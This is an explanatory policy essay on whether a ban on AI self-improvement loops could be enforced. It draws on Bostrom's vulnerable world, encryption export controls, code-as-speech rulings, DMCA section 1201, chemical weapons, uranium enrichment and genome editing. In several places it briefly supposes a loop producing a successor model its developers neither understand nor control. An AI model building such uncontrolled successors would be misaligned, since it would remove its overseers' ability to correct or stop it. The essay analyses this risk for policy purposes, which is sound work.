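Contrary to the laptop argument, a ban on self-improvement could be useful even if the authorities couldn't detect every breach. Few laws are enforced that thoroughly. The police never hear about many thefts, and tax inspectors audit only some returns, but laws against theft and tax evasion still do a lot of good. They deter people, let courts punish some offenders and make it harder to earn a living from the offence.

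Application rules also depend on partial detection. The police don't need to watch people they have no reason to suspect, but they will sometimes arrive too late.

Whether partial detection is enough depends on how likely each breach is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that 10,000 people would run a forbidden loop in a given year if there were no ban, and that each loop has the same small, independent chance of causing one:

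| Loops that the ban prevents | Loops that still run | Chance of a catastrophe if each loop has a 1 in 1,000 chance | Chance if each loop has a 1 in 10 million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 99% | 100 | 10% | 0.001% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 1% | 0.0001% |

Near-total detection is justified only if each self-improvement loop is very dangerous, because a ban that prevents 90% of loops would then still leave a catastrophe more likely than not. The same ban achieves very little if each loop is nearly harmless, since there was little danger to prevent. If the harm from each breach is limited, preventing 90% of the breaches prevents about 90% of the harm.

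### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines the most dangerous case. He compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. Most of those drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one could be a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". Building a nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have built one by passing an electric current through metal placed between sheets of glass. Only a tiny fraction of people would want to destroy a city, but among billions that is still many people. Governments couldn't ban glass and metal, and punishing people afterwards wouldn't save the cities.

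Bostrom concludes that a civilisation in this position would probably need extremely effective preventive policing. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones. Software would monitor it all the time, and human officers would check anything suspicious. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of the world's total income. He doesn't claim that the world should build it, and he acknowledges that a despotic government could abuse it.

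In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), Maxwell Tabarrok replies that a global government with such powers could itself cause a catastrophe, and that holding back new technology is also dangerous because technology provides protection too. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), David Manheim describes a risk that preventive policing might not catch. Complex, closely connected systems could collapse without anyone intending harm. A self-improving laboratory could fail this way if a flaw passed unnoticed from one model to the next, even if every employee obeyed the law.

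Self-improvement could be worse than easy nukes in one respect, because a careless hobbyist could start a dangerous loop by accident, whereas easy nukes endanger a city only if somebody wants to destroy it. If loops run on laptops were that dangerous, the people to worry about would include many well-meaning programmers.

Small loops meet only half of Bostrom's condition for monitoring everyone. They are easy to run, and no government could realistically ban the materials. But the documented loops mostly sped up programs or raised scores on particular tasks, then levelled off, and they show no sign of the destructive power the condition also requires. His argument therefore does not currently support monitoring private computers.

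That could change if a company released the weights of a model that could do frontier research by itself, or help an amateur make a pathogen. The danger would then come mostly from the model, with or without a loop around it. Inspectors could stop a release by watching the few developers that, for now, have enough compute to train such a model. Easy nukes offer no such convenient place to intervene, because glass and metal are everywhere. After a release, governments would have to rely on checkpoints such as DNA screening, on better defences, or on the kind of surveillance that Bostrom describes.

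## What internet regulation and other precedents show

One argument for regulating applications relies on a comparison with the internet. Governments punish fraud, threats and illegal images online, but they don't ration bandwidth. Proponents conclude that governments should likewise regulate what people use self-improving AI for and leave the technique alone.

### The layers principle

*The Layers Principle* (Solum and Chung, 2004) provides the best theoretical support for this view. It describes the internet as six layers. The top layer is the content that people exchange, and the next is applications such as the Web. Below these, three layers of software package and route the data, and the bottom layer consists of cables and satellite links. Solum and Chung's principle is that a law should act at the layer where the problem lies, or as near to it as possible.

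Solum and Chung give the example of a country that cuts its physical connection to the rest of the internet to keep out pornography. The country also loses baseball scores and scholarly papers, while determined users still reach the forbidden material by telephone line or satellite. Solum and Chung argue that the rule blocks both too much and too little because of how the internet is designed. They add that separate layers make invention easier, since Tim Berners-Lee could build the Web without asking anyone to change the network beneath it.

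Other specialists have criticised parts of the paper but not its main idea. Princeton CITP's *Layers* agrees that layering is central to any well-designed network, and Laboratorium's *Why Can't the English Learn How to Speak?* (2007) finds the arguments for regulating one layer at a time reasonable.

AI also has something like layers, with chips at the bottom, then the model, the scaffold, and what people do with the agent. If someone uses an agent to commit fraud, the problem is at the top layer, so the principle supports regulating the application. But a laboratory loop could do harm before anyone uses the product, by creating a successor that its developers neither understand nor control. That problem arises during development, so the same principle would support regulating the development technique.

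Compute rules fit the principle worst. A cap on chips aimed at self-improvement would also restrict weather forecasting, and it would miss agents that improve through better scaffolds. But this objection is weaker for AI than for the internet. Engineers designed the internet's lower layers to carry all content the same way, whereas the amount of compute behind a model strongly affects what the model can do. A limit on chips therefore affects AI's upper layers more than a limit on cables affects internet content.

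### What corresponds to bandwidth

Compute is the obvious counterpart of bandwidth, because both are general-purpose capacity that people buy by the unit. But if governments are right to leave bandwidth alone, the comparison implies that they should leave compute alone too. It therefore can't support the laptop argument's conclusion that governments should regulate both applications and compute. If bandwidth stands for the technique instead, nothing in the comparison corresponds to compute, so it can't show whether or how to regulate compute.

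Governments can ignore bandwidth partly because most online harms don't depend on it. A fraudulent email takes up a few kilobytes, and a threat is no worse over a faster connection. An attack that floods a website with traffic is an exception. By contrast, more chips speed up a laboratory's self-improvement loop, so they could bring about a runaway loop sooner, if one is possible.

Published content is also visible, so readers can complain about it and courts can examine it. A self-improvement loop inside a laboratory produces nothing for the public to read until the company releases a model, and perhaps not even then. Regulators can often wait for complaints about online content, but if they did the same here, they would learn about the loop very late.

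The comparison's premise is also only partly true, because states do regulate networks. Broadcasters and mobile phone companies need licences to use the radio spectrum. Egypt's government shut down most of the country's internet for several days in 2011. A 1994 US law gave the government power to make telecommunications carriers build wiretapping into their networks. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) count that law as a major victory for the government.

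Internet regulation therefore says little about whether a ban on a technique could work. Past attempts to control particular techniques are better evidence.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was almost entirely a military technology. When academics began publishing on it, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, hoped for legal limits on research. The committee that studied the question proposed only that researchers voluntarily show the NSA their papers.

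The government had more success with products. It classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed an individual licence for each foreign customer. American computer companies made more than half their sales abroad, and producing a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else was expensive, so many left strong encryption out. The export rule therefore limited encryption inside the United States, even though no law restricted its use there. Diffie and Landau, who worked for a computer company and opposed the export controls, judge that these succeeded for forty of their fifty years.

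Export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s, when internet commerce created a large demand for it. New America reports that by the middle of the decade, experts were predicting billions of dollars in losses for American companies. In 1992 the government agreed to streamline exports of products with short keys, but a personal computer could break those keys in about a month. The programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote a free email program, PGP, that used far longer keys. A grand jury investigated him for more than a year and then dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan, and the government made no attempt to stop it. In January 2000 the government abandoned most of the controls.

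Diffie and Landau attribute the controls' failure partly to open-source software, which volunteers around the world write and share. The controls had depended on identifiable manufacturers that could lose sales. AI laboratories fit that description, but someone who posts a self-improving scaffold is more like Zimmermann. The comparison is imperfect because a scaffold's performance depends on the model it runs on, while PGP worked as well on a home computer as anywhere else.

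The 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models also affected Americans. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, reports that the controls barred only foreign nationals, but that Anthropic complied by shutting the models down for everyone. A government can evidently restrict a hosted model very quickly, but not one that people have already downloaded.

### Code as speech

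Free-speech law made the encryption controls harder to defend, and it would also affect a ban on self-improvement. As a doctoral student, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department told him he needed a licence to export the program, his paper about it and his instructions in English, although it later exempted the paper.

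Bernstein sued, and the Ninth Circuit decided in his favour in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). The case concerned source code, the form of a program that people write and read, which a computer has to translate into object code before running it. The court reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a prior restraint, a limit on speech before it occurs, which American courts rarely allow. This one had especially weak safeguards, because officials had almost unlimited discretion, an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the president, and applicants couldn't appeal to a court.

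The case is weak authority for the claim that code is speech, though people often cite it as proof. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, then declared it moot after the government changed its rules. The judges also took no position on object code. Federal courts disagreed about the encryption rules, and the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* explains that the result usually depended on whether a court saw the software as mainly expressive or mainly functional.

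A February 2026 ruling moved further from the idea that all code is speech. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed residents computer files for printing guns. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. It observed that laws against distributing destructive computer viruses don't automatically violate free speech. In August, the publisher of the gun files asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree (Defense Distributed (2026)). A month later, the Court ordered New Jersey to respond, according to *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (Edwards (2026)).

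*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) applies this body of law to AI and argues that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. A Lawfare essay agrees about weights, reasoning that they only instruct a machine, whereas people use source code to explain ideas to each other. Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system for releasing models. Making AI research secret would be much harder, because the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

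Their model for such secrecy is the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts some nuclear research even when it was done outside government. However, Diffie and Landau note that the courts have never ruled on whether this part of the act is constitutional, and they think the government would almost certainly have lost the one case that came close to a ruling.

Under these rulings, a ban on running small loops would be easier to defend in court than a ban on sharing them. If the woman with the email agent posts its code to explain her method, she is communicating with other programmers and has a reasonable claim to protection. If she only runs it overnight, she is giving instructions to a computer, which the Second Circuit has said is never protected speech. But a ban on running loops would be much harder to enforce, because running one in private leaves little evidence.

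Compute rules have a legal advantage. Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?* explains that governments have more freedom to restrict expression when the rule doesn't depend on what is being expressed. For example, a city may limit the volume of all outdoor concerts, but it may not single out one musical genre. A cap on chips would likewise apply regardless of what the owner wanted to compute or say.

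### Tools for breaking digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 US law, comes closer to banning a technique. It protects the digital locks that publishers put on films, music and software. *Catch 1201* divides it into three bans, one on breaking a lock to gain access to a work and two on trafficking in tools for breaking locks. Every three years the government can grant temporary exemptions for breaking locks, but Smith told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the law allows none for the tools.

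The tool bans have worked against defendants whom the courts could identify. In *Universal Studios v. Corley*, a magazine publisher had posted DeCSS, a program that unscrambles DVDs. An appeals court upheld an order forbidding him to post or link to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*. In 2009 another court stopped the software company RealNetworks from selling a program for copying DVDs. But DeCSS had already spread across the internet, and anyone who wanted it could still find it.

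The law also harmed legitimate researchers. Edward Felten, a Princeton professor, faced legal threats over his plan to present research on music locks, and prosecutors charged a visiting Russian programmer, Dmitry Sklyarov. EFF's *Unintended Consequences* argues that in practice the law has suppressed legitimate work instead of stopping piracy. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Report on Section 1201* defends the law's basic structure but recommends broader exemptions for security and encryption research. EFF replied that the office cited no data showing that the law had helped creators or the digital economy.

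Neither side has much evidence. Asay (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the DMCA's Anti-Circumvention Provisions*, found that researchers had hardly studied section 1201 empirically in nearly 25 years, so most of what people believe about it comes from anecdotes. Still, the cases suggest that a ban on self-improving scaffolds would keep them out of commercial products and leave copies circulating among hobbyists. It might also frighten safety researchers who need to build such scaffolds to study them.

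### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention faces a definition problem much like that of a rule on AI techniques. Many poisons have peaceful uses, so a simple list of banned chemicals would either cripple industry or leave gaps. The treaty combines lists with a purpose test. Under this test, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or manufacturing, and has types and quantities that fit that purpose.

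Inspectors use the lists to decide where to look. The strictest list includes nerve agents such as sarin, and a member state may hold no more than a tonne in total of the chemicals on it. The loosest list includes phosgene, which factories use to make plastics, but a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year must declare it. Chlorine is on none of the lists, but gassing people with it is still illegal under the purpose test.

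By July 2023 the treaty's members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. But international investigators found that Syria used sarin and chlorine after joining in 2013.

A law on self-improvement could copy this structure. It could forbid anyone to develop AI that builds its successors without human control, and separately list things that companies must declare, such as training runs started by agents. The general clause would cover methods nobody had thought of when the law was passed, and auditors could count the items on the list. The purpose test would be harder to apply to AI than to chemical weapons, because the operators of a laboratory with ten thousand AI researchers can truthfully say they hope to cure diseases, whereas there is no innocent explanation for a factory holding ten tonnes of sarin.

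### Uranium enrichment

Uranium enrichment is a better match for a self-improvement loop in a laboratory, because the same equipment can produce reactor fuel or weapons material, depending on how far the operator goes. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need 3 to 5%, and weapons need about 90%. Centrifuges raise the proportion gradually, and most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb is done by the time it reaches 5%.

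The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets countries without nuclear weapons enrich uranium if they accept inspections. Inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is and test dust from the plant for traces of higher enrichment. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how close a laboratory's self-improvement loop is to running out of control.

The nuclear non-proliferation system has limited the spread of nuclear weapons but not stopped it. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which later built a bomb, and his network went on to supply Iran, Libya and North Korea. Mark and Scher count nine countries with nuclear weapons and no widely reported case of a private group having one. A buyer with stolen designs still needed uranium, specialised parts and years of work, whereas someone who steals an AI model's weights needs only enough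 chips to run them.

Mark and Scher also describe an early success for secrecy. In 1940 physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, withheld several papers that might have helped Germany build a bomb. One showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got the wrong result and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it. A few experts who shared a fear of Nazi Germany could keep such a secret, but AI research has many more participants, and they disagree about whether the danger is real.

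### Heritable genome editing

Scientists can edit the genes of a human embryo with tools that are cheap and common in biology laboratories, and any resulting child would pass the changes on. Dozens of countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, though many allow research on embryos that nobody will implant. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

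The authorities did not prevent the experiment, so good detection does not explain the ban's success. The ban benefits from a bottleneck, because an edited embryo needs a fertility clinic and a willing mother, and a birth is hard to hide for long. The professional norm is also strong, and most parents have little to gain because clinics can already screen embryos for many inherited diseases. Through 2025 no other scientist had announced such a birth, although a few American start-ups were exploring the technology.

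This precedent is the most encouraging one for banning a technique, because the ban has largely held even though the tools are cheap. But a small self-improvement loop has no step comparable to a pregnancy, which requires a professional's help. Such a loop also offers an immediate benefit that few people think it is wrong to seek.

### Conditions for a ban that holds

These precedents differ in many ways, and five cases can't prove a general rule. They do point to several conditions that make a ban on a technique easier to maintain:

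| Condition | Where it helped | Small loops | Laboratory loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Enriched uranium | No, once a capable model is free to download | Yes, while they need many advanced chips |
| Few capable actors | Encryption before the 1990s | No | Yes, a handful of companies |
| Visible traces | Chemical plants, uranium dust | Hardly any | The data centre is visible, but the loop is visible only from inside |
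| Shared norms | Genome editing | No | Beginning to form, but disputed |
| Little to gain from breaking the ban | Genome editing | No, though the gains are modest | No, the commercial and military gains could be enormous |

Small loops meet none of these conditions, so a ban on them would probably fail as the controls on PGP and DeCSS did. Laboratory loops meet the first two, and inspectors with access to a company could do much to meet the third.

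AI companies have begun to develop their own norms. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). He wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. A voluntary two-week wait puts a company at little disadvantage, so it is weak evidence that the norm would survive serious competition. But it sets a standard that outsiders could check, and rivals would now have to explain why they don't follow it.

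Demand is the greatest obstacle to banning laboratory loops. The encryption controls lasted while few customers wanted encryption, and collapsed within a decade once every online shop needed it. AI companies already want to automate their research, and each has reason to fear that a competitor will do so first. The nuclear precedent is more hopeful, since many governments that could have built a bomb chose not to. But those governments had treaties, inspections and often a powerful ally to protect them, and AI companies so far have nothing comparable.
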